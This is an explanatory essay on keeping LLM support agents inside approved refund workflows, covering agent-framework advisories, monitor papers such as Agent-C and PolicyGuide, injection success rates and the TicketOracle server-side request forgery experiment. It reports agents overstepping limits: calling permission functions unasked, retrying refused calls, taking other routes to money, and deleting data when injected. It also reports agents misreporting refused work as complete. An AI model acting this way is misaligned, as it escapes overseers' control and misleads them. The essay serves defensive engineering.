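Models also try another method when the obvious one is blocked. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a case from testing. Vuppala's team had an enterprise assistant that could file requests for access to other systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request it was supposed to file and tried to call the function that changes permissions.

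Nobody had attacked the assistant or told it to grant access. Filing the request would have meant waiting for someone who was away, and a more direct function was available. The case shows that this behaviour can occur without prompt injection. It is a single account from the product's own developers, with no logs and no count of how often it happened, so it can't show that such behaviour is common.

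A role check might have been enough in Vuppala's case. The assistant's job was to file requests, so its account never needed permission to grant access. Vuppala recommends keeping that permission in a separate service whose credentials the agent never receives. Maya's assistant is harder to restrict because its job includes paying refunds, so it needs permission to pay them even though there are some it must not pay.

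Vuppala also argues that the application should refuse a forbidden call whatever the reason for it, even if the agent was only trying to help somebody meet a deadline. This makes the order check simpler to write than a defence against prompt injection, since the code doesn't have to work out why the model made the call.

The model may keep trying after a refusal, though. *Tool approvals*, in the documentation for AI SDK, a JavaScript library for building applications on language models, suggests telling the model not to retry a tool call that a person has denied, because it may otherwise keep asking for approval of the same action. The model might also try another route. If the payment tool rejects a call because the refund has no approval, the model might edit the status field, add the refund to the evening batch or issue store credit instead. The application therefore has to check the order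 of the steps on every route that gives the customer money or credit.

### Published faults in agent software

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for building agents. Its JavaScript package lets developers supply a function that approves or refuses each tool call. According to GitLab's *GHSA-h2w2-v7j6-xqm4* (2026), from version 1.4.0 until the fix in 1.7.2, the package ran each tool before calling the approval function. A refusal stopped the agent from continuing but could not undo what the tool had done.

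The fault arose because PraisonAI passed its tools to AI SDK together with the code that runs them. AI SDK runs such tools automatically while it generates the model's reply, unless the developer has marked them as needing approval. The tool had therefore already finished running by the time PraisonAI received the reply and called the approval function.

The full advisory, filed under MITRE's category CWE-863, describes a test that needed no model. The reporter wrote a tool that added one to a counter and an approval function that always refused. The counter went up to one, even though PraisonAI reported that it had rejected the call. When the reporter moved the approval before the tool call, the counter stayed at zero. The false report may be the worst part, because a developer who checked the status would have concluded that the approval function was working.

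PraisonAI did not check for an approval decision before running the tool. The advisory recommends giving AI SDK only descriptions of the tools, calling the approval function when the model requests a tool, and running the tool only if the call is approved. AI SDK's built-in approval feature would also work, since it pauses before the tool runs.

According to GitLab's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026), PraisonAI's Python package recorded approvals only by tool name, so a user who approved one harmless system command also approved every later command in that run, whatever its arguments. A fix has to tie each approval to the arguments as well as the tool.

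OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, could skip the approval step altogether. Its Skill Workshop lets the agent propose new skills (reusable instructions) or changes to existing ones. An operator can set the approval policy to "pending" so that proposals wait for review. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.6* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-53808, in which the agent could include "apply: true" in its tool call and OpenClaw would apply the proposal despite the policy.

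This is an example, in a released product, of a status field that the caller can set. OpenClaw applied the change without checking the call against the operator's policy. Its developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.6, so the agent's argument no longer overrides the policy. The notes for a later test release, *npm openclaw 2026.5.31-beta.3*, describe the agent's tool as applying proposals through a "guarded review flow".

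According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, how much damage the flaw could do depended on the operator's configuration and on whether less trusted input could reach the feature. VulnCheck scored the flaw 6.5 out of ten, while GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026) scored it 5.3 because it rated the attack as more complex.

The third fault, in Google's ADK, involved confirmations in the session history. When ADK received a confirmation, it did not check that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the arguments matched the original call, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026). Google fixed this in version 2.5.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026). The update ties confirmations to the call being executed, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-18236*.

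The records for PraisonAI's JavaScript package, OpenClaw and ADK don't include CWE-841. Those faults are all listed under CWE-863 (incorrect authorization), although GitLab lists OpenClaw's under CWE-807 (security decisions that rely on untrusted input). CWE-841 would suit OpenClaw's fault, because the caller skipped a step. In PraisonAI's late approval, the caller did nothing out of sequence, so that fault seems closer to CWE-696, which MITRE reserves for software that performs its own actions in the wrong order.

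CVELogic's *CWE-841* lists only 46 vulnerabilities, including one from May 2026 in AutoGPT, a platform for automating work with agents. Faults like these are also filed under CWE-863, where CIRCL counts 5,699 vulnerabilities, so the count of 46 is poor evidence that software rarely runs steps out of order.

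## Enforcing the order of steps outside the model

Agent software has run tools before anyone approved them and has let the caller waive an approval. To avoid both faults, a payment tool's code can look up the refund and its approval in the company's database on every call and refuse to pay if either is wrong.

### Paying a refund as one operation

In this pseudocode the model supplies only the refund's number. The user's identity comes from the session and everything else from the database.

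```
pay_refund(refund_id):
    user = identity from the session
    begin transaction
        load and lock the refund, its approval and the user's role

        refuse unless the role may pay refunds
        if the refund is already "paid":
            return the reference of the original payment
        refuse unless the process allows "pay" from the refund's status
        refuse unless the approval is unused and not withdrawn
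        refuse unless the approval names this refund, amount and recipient

        mark the approval as used
        set the refund's status to "paid"
        add a payment order, numbered refund_id, to the outbox
    commit
```

The locks stop anyone from demoting Maya or withdrawing the approval between the checks and the payment. The caller cannot pass in an amount, a recipient or a claim that somebody approved the refund, so planted text can influence only which refund the model asks to pay.

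The approval contains the amount and recipient that the approver saw, so the comparison catches a bank account that somebody has changed since.

Setting the status to "paid" stops this function from paying twice, but the store-credit tool and the evening batch can also give the customer money. Marking the approval as used prevents a second payment by any of them if all three have to use up the approval, because only the first to run will succeed.

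The bank is outside the database, so the transaction can't include the transfer. If the code called the bank first and the commit then failed, the customer would have the money but the record would still be marked "approved". If the code committed first and crashed before calling the bank, the record would be marked "paid" but the customer wouldn't have the money. The transaction therefore writes a payment order to an outbox, a table of messages waiting to go out, and a separate worker keeps sending each order until the bank confirms it. "Paid" then means only that the company has ordered the payment, so a more careful process would have another state for orders that the bank has yet to confirm.

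### Repeated requests

The same payment request can arrive twice because a reply gets lost and the program tries again, or because the model mistakes a question about a payment for an instruction to make one. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to confirm that a finished step had been taken care of, and it repeated the step about 8% of the time.

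With the code above, the second call waits for the first transaction to release its locks, finds that the refund has already been paid, and returns the original reference. If it returned an error instead, the model might try to pay the refund another way.

The worker may also send the same refund request more than once, for instance if the bank's confirmation gets lost. The bank recognises a repeat by the refund's own number, which stays the same even if the model makes a new tool call. If the company does owe the customer a second refund, it creates a new record with its own number and approval.

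### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) is the classic account of what such checks can achieve. It describes a monitor as a security automaton, a state machine that reads each action a program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition for that action, it moves to the next state and the program continues; otherwise, the monitor halts the program.

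δ(state, step) is the state that follows a permitted step. For refunds, δ(verified, approve) = approved and δ(approved, pay) = paid, but δ(verified, pay) is undefined, so a monitor has no transition to make when it receives a request to pay a refund that is only verified. The payment code is a milder version of this monitor because it rejects only that call and lets the assistant continue.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a program enforces exactly the safety properties. A safety property rules out some bad event, and any violation happens at a definite moment and can't be repaired later. "The company never pays a refund without approval" is a safety property, and the monitor enforces it by refusing any unapproved refund.

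"The company eventually pays every approved refund" is a different kind of requirement, called a liveness property. A monitor can never detect a violation of it, because however long a refund has been waiting, the company could still pay it later. With a deadline of five working days, the monitor can detect a late refund, but it can't prevent one by refusing actions. The retailer needs something that acts before the deadline, such as a daily job that finds approved refunds nearing it and either pays them, through the same checks, or alerts a person.

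### Agent-C: rules about earlier calls

The payment code protects one function. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general monitor, Agent-C, which checks every tool call against written rules about earlier calls.

The main kind of rule, Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂), requires that whenever the agent calls tool P and condition φ₁ holds, it has already called tool Q in a way that satisfies φ₂. For example, one rule lets a shop's assistant look up an order only after it has successfully looked up a customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. After rules require a later call. Rules can also use current data through functions that the tool's developers provide. Maya's refunds would need such a function, because Tom's approval is in the database and not among the assistant's own calls.

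When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the session record and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then determines whether any continuation of the session could still satisfy every rule. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call before it runs. An unmet After rule doesn't cause a rejection, since the agent may still make the required call. If the session ends first, Agent-C can only record an error, because refusing calls can't make the agent issue the missing one.

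With open-weight models, Agent-C intervenes while the model generates text. If the solver rejects a call, Agent-C goes back to the tool's name and has the model generate another call from there. Providers of closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C waits for a complete call, checks it and prompts the model again if the call fails. In both cases, every call must pass the solver before it runs.

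Kamath and colleagues tested it on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, and on 34 tasks of their own in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. The table shows retail results. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% |
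| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% |

With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in 100% of tasks. Kamath and colleagues prove that the solver never passes a rule-breaking call, so this result mainly confirms that the software matches its design. The completion rates and the hostile retail tasks are more informative. In the hostile tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own did what the malicious customer wanted in 29% of cases. In one test, the customer had paid by credit card and wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account, and the model tried to do it even though the system prompt prohibited it.

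Agent-C's checks don't rely on a model's judgement, but they slow the agent down. Qwen3-32B took 44% longer per ordinary task. The checks also depend on no other program changing the data while they run. This can't be guaranteed at a retailer where Tom can withdraw an approval at any moment, so the payment code would still need its own transaction.

### PolicyGuide: a model that tracks progress

A monitor attached to tool calls doesn't check everything an agent does. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that even a perfect monitor keeps a whole procedure valid only if it runs before every action that could be the first mistake. For example, a check in the payment code runs only when that code is called, so it can't stop the assistant from telling a customer that an unapproved refund is on its way.

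The paper's system, PolicyGuide, therefore follows the conversation. A model first converts the company's policy into a graph of steps, which people check. Each time the user writes something, a second model, the verifier, reads the conversation and resumes every open request at the step it had reached. It advances through the steps whose conditions are met, stops at the first one whose conditions aren't, and tells the agent what to do next. Ordinary code stores the position of each request between turns, so the record doesn't depend on a model's memory. The verifier still judges whether a step is complete. It is instructed to accept facts only from tool results, but to take the user's own choices from the user's messages.

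Kang and colleagues ran each task four times and counted the tasks that the agent completed every time. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the average share of such tasks across three areas of customer service rose from 42% to 62%. Nearly all of the gain came from telecoms, which rose from 19% to 61%, and airlines, which rose from 46% to 62%. The telecoms policy consists largely of ordered troubleshooting steps. Retail gained less than two percentage points, which could be chance. Retail refunds have few conditions, and most of these don't depend on a long sequence of steps.

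Giving the agent the graph without the verifier worked much less well than using both. On a smaller set of telecoms tasks, the agent alone completed 25%, the agent with the graph in its prompt completed 32.5%, and the full system completed 67.5%. In 160 telecoms runs, PolicyGuide reached the right outcome 142 times but followed every required step in only 90 runs.

An agent can also get past the version they tested by retrying. The gate intercepts the first unauthorised change after each user message and gives the agent corrective advice, then lets further changes through until the user writes again. When Kang and colleagues forced an immediate retry in 13 saved conversations, all 13 calls went through. Zhang and colleagues found that agents do sometimes retry. In one of their tests, on airline tasks, the software returned a forbidden call with the reason but carried it out if the agent sent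 it again. Qwen3-235B resent nine such calls, and eight of them ran while still breaking a rule. In one case, it cancelled a booking "as a goodwill gesture" because the simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised it.

PolicyGuide costs about 34 to 56 cents per task, and tasks take more than five times as long. It looks most useful in front of a payment function that makes its own checks, so that a mistake by the verifier can't release any money. PolicyGuide helps the agent find the next required step, which refusal alone does not do.

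### "LLM-as-Code": the program decides what runs next

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues against letting the model control the order of steps. A program loops, branches and stops exactly as its code specifies, whereas a model chooses the next step by sampling from probabilities and can choose wrongly. If it chooses correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). A better model raises that figure, but not to 100%.

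In this design, the program runs the steps and calls the model only where a step needs judgement. For a refund, the program would load the claim, ask the model whether the customer's photograph shows damage, record the answer, and wait for a person's approval before paying. The model could not skip the approval, whatever the photograph or the customer's message contained, because it never chooses the next step.

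Qi and colleagues' evidence for this claim about order is indirect. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, their agent completed 86.8% of tasks in at most 15 steps using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps. However, OSWorld measures whether the agent completes the task, and Qi and colleagues don't count how often either agent skipped a required step. The claim therefore rests on their argument, which seems sound for any step that the program actually controls.

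A program that enforces the order of steps can still depend on the model's judgement if it asks the model whether a condition has been met. Suppose a customer writes that Tom approved the refund by phone. The message has no effect if the program reads the approval from the database, but it may decide which branch runs if a step instead asks the model "Has a manager approved this?" PolicyGuide's verifier is instructed to disregard such a claim, but it has to read the message and could fail to do so. Agent-C's solver does not use the message, provided that the rule refers to the database.

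A program that controls the assistant doesn't control the refund page or the evening batch. These need the same check, and the simplest place to put it is the payment function they all call.

### Showing, telling and refusing

Few experiments have separated the effect of telling an agent the state of a task from the effect of enforcing that state. Zhang and colleagues did so by keeping the model and tasks the same and changing only how the state reached the agent.

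Each test, or episode, was a scripted purchasing project with ten steps, some of which required others to be complete. Over 44 turns, a simulated user requested steps out of order, changed the plan halfway through and mentioned finished steps again. Each step was a tool that wrote to a file, so the researchers could see exactly what had run. They compared five conditions:

- **Raw transcript:** the agent had only the plan and the conversation so far.
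- **Checklist:** it also received an accurate list of completed, blocked and cancelled steps.
- **Directive:** each turn included an instruction based on the state, such as "step 4 is blocked, do not perform it".
- **State gate:** the agent received the directive, and software refused any call to a step that was blocked, cancelled or already complete.
- **Request-bound gate:** the software also refused any step that the user's latest message hadn't requested.

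The table shows results for Qwen3.6-35B, the smaller of two models, over 50 episodes per condition. A step is premature if the agent ran it even though its prerequisites were incomplete when the user asked for it.

| Condition | Episodes without error | Premature steps | Unrequested steps | Repeated steps | Calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 26 | 49 | 13 | 7 | – |
| Checklist | 29 | 51 | 14 | 14 | – |
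| Directive | 44 | 18 | 14 | 53 | – |
| State gate | 44 | 15 | 21 | 0 | 63 |
| Request-bound gate | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

With the raw transcript, the agent ran about one premature step per episode, and the checklist did not change that. The directive helped much more. The checklist may have been weak partly because of how models treat a new request. In a related test without tools, Qwen3-235B repeated finished steps 52 times, and 42 of those replies never mentioned that the step was complete. The model checked that the prerequisites were met and went ahead.

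The state gate refused 63 calls, 62 for steps already complete and one for a cancelled step. It stopped no premature steps. With the directive alone, the agent repeated finished steps 53 times, sometimes by resending a whole batch of earlier calls, and with the gate it repeated none. The number of episodes without error stayed at 44, presumably because the repeats were concentrated in episodes that had other errors. Repeats would matter much more to a retailer than their effect on this score, because each one could be another payment.

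The larger model, Qwen3-235B, completed 17 episodes without error with only the raw transcript, 31 with the checklist, 48 with the directive and 49 with either gate. Neither gate refused any of its calls. Stronger models also narrow the gap by making fewer errors without a gate. In the version without tools, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned before each reply and made no errors in 32 episodes with only the transcript, once the plan clearly stated that each step should run once. An honest user with a strong model may therefore rarely need the gate. However, the simulated users were always cooperative, and nobody planted text to steer the agent.

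### When the agent does the missing step itself

The 15 premature and 21 unrequested steps that got past the state gate had the same cause. When the user asked for a blocked step, the agent ran the missing prerequisites, which nobody had requested, and then ran the blocked step, which should have waited. The gate correctly checked each call against the state at that moment, which permitted the call each time.

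The refund process can't rely on an order check alone to prevent this, because the check confirms only that an approval came before the payment, not that anyone wanted the approval to happen.

The request-bound gate closed this gap by comparing each call with what the user had asked for. A separate model call, the matcher, read the user's latest message and identified the one step it referred to, and the gate refused everything else. The 36 errors fell to none. Episodes without error rose from 44 to 48, but with only 50 episodes per condition, that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.22). The disappearance of both kinds of error is harder to attribute to chance. Binding made no difference to Qwen3-235B, which hadn't been running unrequested steps with the gate alone.

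The main drawback is that enforcement again depends on a model's judgement. In the version without tools, the matcher was right every time on the standard requests. When another model reworded them, its accuracy fell to just under 98%, and the state gate's success rate fell from 100% to 78%. A single misread message was enough to fail an episode, because the software wrongly reported a step as complete or blocked and the agent acted on that report. The raw transcript and checklist conditions, which don't use the matcher, didn't get significantly worse.

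Refusing calls based on the matcher's output can do even more damage when requests are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues also tested this on PM-Bench, a simulated week in which an agent has to notice when each of its planned tasks is due. With Qwen3.6-35B, the gate refused about 22 choices per run, about 17 of which were correct. The agent scored 0.55 with the gate, compared with 0.63 with no help.

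Binding also prevents initiative that a user might welcome, such as collecting missing quotes before placing a requested order. The extra model calls are a minor drawback by comparison. In the tests without tools, agents behind a state gate gave shorter replies, and total token use, including the matcher's, was no higher than with the raw transcript.

### Approvals that an agent cannot grant

In Maya's case, the missing prerequisite is a person's decision. If the assistant can call the approval function, it can approve a verified refund and then pay it, and both calls will be permitted steps. The rule against approving one's own request doesn't prevent this when a colleague requested the refund, because Maya, as a support lead, may approve it. The record would show two people's names, although only one of them had made a decision.

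The approval function itself has to reject calls from the assistant, because the model may reach it by another route even if it isn't on the assistant's tool list. This won't work if the assistant uses the same token as Maya's browser, so the application should give the assistant a separate token that identifies Maya but marks the caller as an agent. The approval function should reject every token with that mark. The application can also require a step from the approver that can't be completed with text alone, such as touching a security key.

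Tom's assistant needs the same restriction. If Maya's assistant could request refunds and Tom's could approve them, a planted message that both assistants read might trigger both steps, and requiring two people would then add little protection.

When Tom opens a refund to approve it, the page should show the amount and recipient from the database, not the assistant's summary. Once he confirms, the server copies those values into the approval record, along with the refund number and Tom's name. The payment code later checks the payment against this record, which can be used only once.

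To test Agent-C on policies that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which records the consent in the session. If the model can call that tool itself, the solver verifies only that the model reported a confirmation, and the model could falsely report one to finish its task.

The assistant can complete some prerequisites itself. Verifying a claim, for example, is a task rather than an act of consent, and the retailer may be happy for the assistant to do it without being asked. The code that compares the claim with the delivery records should then set the "verified" status, because a tool that only sets the status would let the assistant skip the comparison. The experiment's gate followed a similar rule and marked a step complete only on evidence that its tool had run.

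With approvals protected this way, the assistant could still pay an approved refund that Maya hadn't asked it to pay. The company had already agreed to that payment, so the harm is probably small. If it matters, Maya can request the payment by pressing a button next to the refund, which identifies it exactly without a matcher.

### Rigid workflows and wrong rules

On the benchmarks, enforcing fixed workflows has mostly helped agents complete more tasks. Agent-C raised the completion rate of every model tested. A gate that Zhang and colleagues built from an airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. Refusing a call can help because a wrong change would have failed the task, while a refusal lets the agent try something else. The gain depends on how often the agent would break a rule. The same gate made no significant difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which made a change the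 gate could have caught in only 3.5% of the episodes run without it.

These benchmarks can't resolve this question because they score every policy breach as a failure and include no customers for whom a sensible manager would make an exception. The retailer will have such customers, so it can add a manager's override to its table of permitted steps. The override is a form of approval, so the assistant must not be able to grant it.

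A fixed order also suits some tasks better than others. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may do better when left in charge of open-ended tasks, such as research with no known stages. A support assistant does both kinds of work. It can read messages, search help pages and draft replies in any order, while code controls the few steps that lead to a payment.

The other objection is that the rules may be wrong, in which case a strict gate enforces the mistake every time. One of Agent-C's rules may be an example. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". A gift card that doesn't belong to the customer would therefore pass unless the refund tool makes a further check.

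Rules can also forbid too much. In 35 of the 68 cases where Zhang and colleagues' gate left a required step undone, the cause was a rule that a model had extracted wrongly from the written plan. When a model converted the same airline policy a second time, the resulting rules blocked 10 of 49 correct actions, while the version that the researchers had audited blocked none. However, the rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced for Kamath and colleagues' retail tasks worked as well as their handwritten ones. A model can evidently produce a good first draft of the rules, but somebody has to test it.

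Some of that testing can be done without knowing the right answers. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple program that checked for steps with no completion code, cancelled steps that other steps still required, and steps that required each other in a circle. It flagged every episode in which a faulty rule had led to a missed step. The retailer could run the same checks on its refund process, then replay a few hundred past refunds to see which ones the new rules would have blocked.

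A correct refusal can still mislead people if the agent doesn't report it. In one of the tests without tools, the gate refused 86 attempts by Qwen3.6-35B, and 70 of the agent's replies read as though the work was complete. The software had sent the agent notice of each refusal only on the next turn. When it sent the notice before the agent replied, none of 89 refusals produced a misleading reply. The payment tool should therefore return its refusal, with the reason, as the result of the call, so that the model has it before writing to Maya or the customer.

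## How these flaws increase the harm from prompt injection

Stale privileges and unenforced workflows don't make a model easier to fool, but they affect what it costs the company when somebody fools one.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Prompt injection sometimes succeeds.
2. When it succeeds, the most harm it can do depends on which actions the application will carry out for the agent.
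3. Stale privileges and unenforced workflows add actions that the application should have refused.
4. Both flaws therefore raise the expected harm, even if injection succeeds no more often than before.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) make a similar division in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, splitting each attack in their risk assessment for a healthcare assistant into preconditions, execution and impact. The attacker first needs a way in, such as control over some of the text that the model reads, and then carries out the injection. Some controls make those two stages harder, while others limit the damage, for instance by narrowing the data that the assistant can reach. Role checks and order checks mostly belong to the second group.

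Let p be the chance that a planted message gets the model to make the calls the attacker wants. Let A be the set of actions the application will carry out in that session, and L(A) the largest loss anyone could cause with them. The expected loss from one message is at most p × L(A). Either flaw adds actions to A, so both L(A) and the limit on the expected loss rise or stay the same.

A higher limit raises the expected loss only if attackers use the added actions. If a fraction q of successful injections use them, at an average extra cost of d, the expected loss per message rises by p × q × d. A customer who plants text can't see Maya's role or the code behind the payment tool, so q may be tiny for an obscure permission. It is probably large for refunds, since money is the obvious thing to want from a refund assistant.

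The conclusion also assumes that the flaw leaves p unchanged. That seems roughly right, because the model receives the same message either way and has no information about whether the payment code will use an old role. The two cases differ only after a refusal, when the model may stop or try something else.

### How often injection succeeds

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, publishes its results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. The December 2026 figures below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The July figures come from the Claude Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). All these figures concern indirect injection.

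| Model | Date | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December | 15 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December | 15 | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 15 | 20.0% |

The test may have changed between July and December, so small differences between the two dates mean little, but such changes could not explain the gap between 2% and 94%. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable. A retailer might well choose such a model to keep customer data on its own machines.

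In OpenAI's own tests in August, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives robustness scores for the model's successor, GPT-6 Sol, that imply success rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones. Against GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks, the kind relevant to Maya's assistant, succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages count successful attempts in its test environments. They don't give the chance of a breach at a real company, where most messages aren't attacks.

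Repeated attempts make a prompt injection much more likely to succeed. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The measured figure is 2%, which suggests that attacks fail in some test scenarios however often the attacker tries. The gap is larger for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. In November 2025, a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 99%.

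The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A support assistant doesn't closely resemble either setting, so the retailer can't take its own p from published results. It also can't limit an attacker to one attempt, because a support desk has to accept messages from anyone who claims to be a customer.

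### Maya's refunds with one flaw and with both

At 10:20 the database lists Maya in the view-only role, and the planted message tells the assistant to pay refunds that nobody has approved. Suppose 300 such refunds of $200 each are open, the assistant makes 30 payment calls a minute, and somebody stops it after ten minutes. The table shows how much money the assistant pays out through Maya's session if the injection succeeds.

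| | Order enforced | Order not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| **Payment tool reads her current role** | $0 | $0 |
| **Payment tool reads her stale role** | $0 | $60,000 |

With both flaws, the loss is 10 × 30 × $200 = $60,000. With an unenforced order alone, the tool would happily pay an unapproved refund, but it refuses Maya because her role no longer covers payments. With a stale role alone, she passes the role check and the tool then refuses each refund for lack of an approval. (It would still pay any approved refunds that were waiting, but the company owes that money anyway.)

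In tests, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time against Opus 5 and 20% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If those rates applied to the retailer, the expected loss would be $1,200 with Opus 5 and $12,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5 would therefore reduce the expected loss by 90%, while adding either missing check would eliminate it with either model.

Ten minutes is a guess about how quickly somebody would notice the attack. If it ran until Maya's token expired at 10:45, it would cost $150,000, provided there were enough open refunds.

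Fixing either the stale role or the order would save $60,000 in this example, and fixing the other afterwards would save nothing more. The loss therefore can't be divided between the two flaws. The second fix is still worthwhile, because Maya at 10:20 is an unusual user.

### When one flaw is enough

Most people who can pay refunds are supposed to be able to. Tom is still a support lead, and his session holds his current role. If his assistant reads the same planted message and the application doesn't enforce the order of the workflow steps, all 300 unapproved refunds go out and the company loses the same $60,000. Even perfect revocation wouldn't prevent this loss, because none of Tom's privileges are stale.

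Suppose the retailer has 20 support leads who each keep the assistant open for 1,500 hours a year. It demotes one lead a month, and a demoted lead's session can keep the old role for up to 45 minutes. If the application doesn't enforce the order of workflow steps, payments are exposed during all 30,000 hours of sessions a year. Stale roles expose payments for at most nine hours a year, and only if the step order is also unenforced, so enforcing the order looks much more urgent for payments.

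That comparison slightly understates the value of the role check, because it treats demotions as random. Someone who has just lost a role usually knows it, may be angry, and can choose when to act. The window can also be far longer than 45 minutes if a live connection or a queued task keeps the old permission active.

A stale role can expose data even if the application enforces the order of refund steps perfectly. Suppose support leads can open customers' saved bank details and people in Maya's new role can't. The payment tool rejects every call that the planted message prompts the assistant to make. But if the tool that opens bank details still checks her old role, the assistant can read the details and put them in a reply. No order check runs, because opening a record isn't a step in the refund process.

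At 30 calls a minute, the assistant could open 300 customers' details in ten minutes. The two-by-two table leaves out this loss because it has no obvious price, but it may be worse than the $60,000 because nobody can reverse a leak.

### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a small and deliberately flawed concert website, to see how much the outcome depends on the model. Visitors ask its assistant about prices and reviews, and the assistant answers by calling its only tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. The same machine runs an administrative service that holds user records and can delete users and events. The service accepts requests only from that machine, so outsiders can't reach it directly, but the assistant can, because it runs there. Getting a server to send requests that the attacker couldn't send directly is called server-side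 request forgery.

In four scenarios, the researchers typed the attack into the chat, trying to make the assistant probe the machine for other services, read user records, delete data, or delete data through an address that returns an empty reply. In a fifth, they planted instructions in a concert review, and an innocent visitor then asked what people thought of the concert. They ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten.

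| Model | Probe | Read records | Delete | Delete, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
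| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same in every row, but all 40 direct attacks succeeded with Llama and none did with GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.6. The models between those extremes did not become more careful as the stakes rose. Gemini carried out the ordinary deletion in all ten trials but never probed for services, even though probing changes nothing. It deleted nothing when the address returned an empty reply.

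DeepSeek and Qwen carried out nearly every direct attack, but the planted review never succeeded against either model. In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, indirect attacks worked far more often than direct ones. The strength of the attacks may explain the difference, since OpenAI trained a model to invent its attacks, whereas Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not try to optimise theirs. They also counted the planted review as a success only if the assistant both fetched the forbidden address and repeated the data to the visitor, so a fetch without a visible leak counted as a failure.

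In this experiment, hardening meant adding rules to the system prompt that listed the addresses and events the assistant was allowed to look up and told it to refuse anything else. The rules stopped every direct attack on every model. With the planted review, successful attacks fell from five to none on GPT-oss but rose from six to ten on Llama.

The review contained a fake notice that the list of permitted addresses had grown, and having such a list in the prompt may have made the notice more convincing to Llama. The list may also have had no effect, since a shift from six to ten could easily be chance. The researchers also ran all ten trials in one conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. Opus 4.6's refusals, for instance, got shorter each time. Still, a rule in the prompt plainly didn't protect Llama, and a check in the fetching code wouldn't have depended on Llama.

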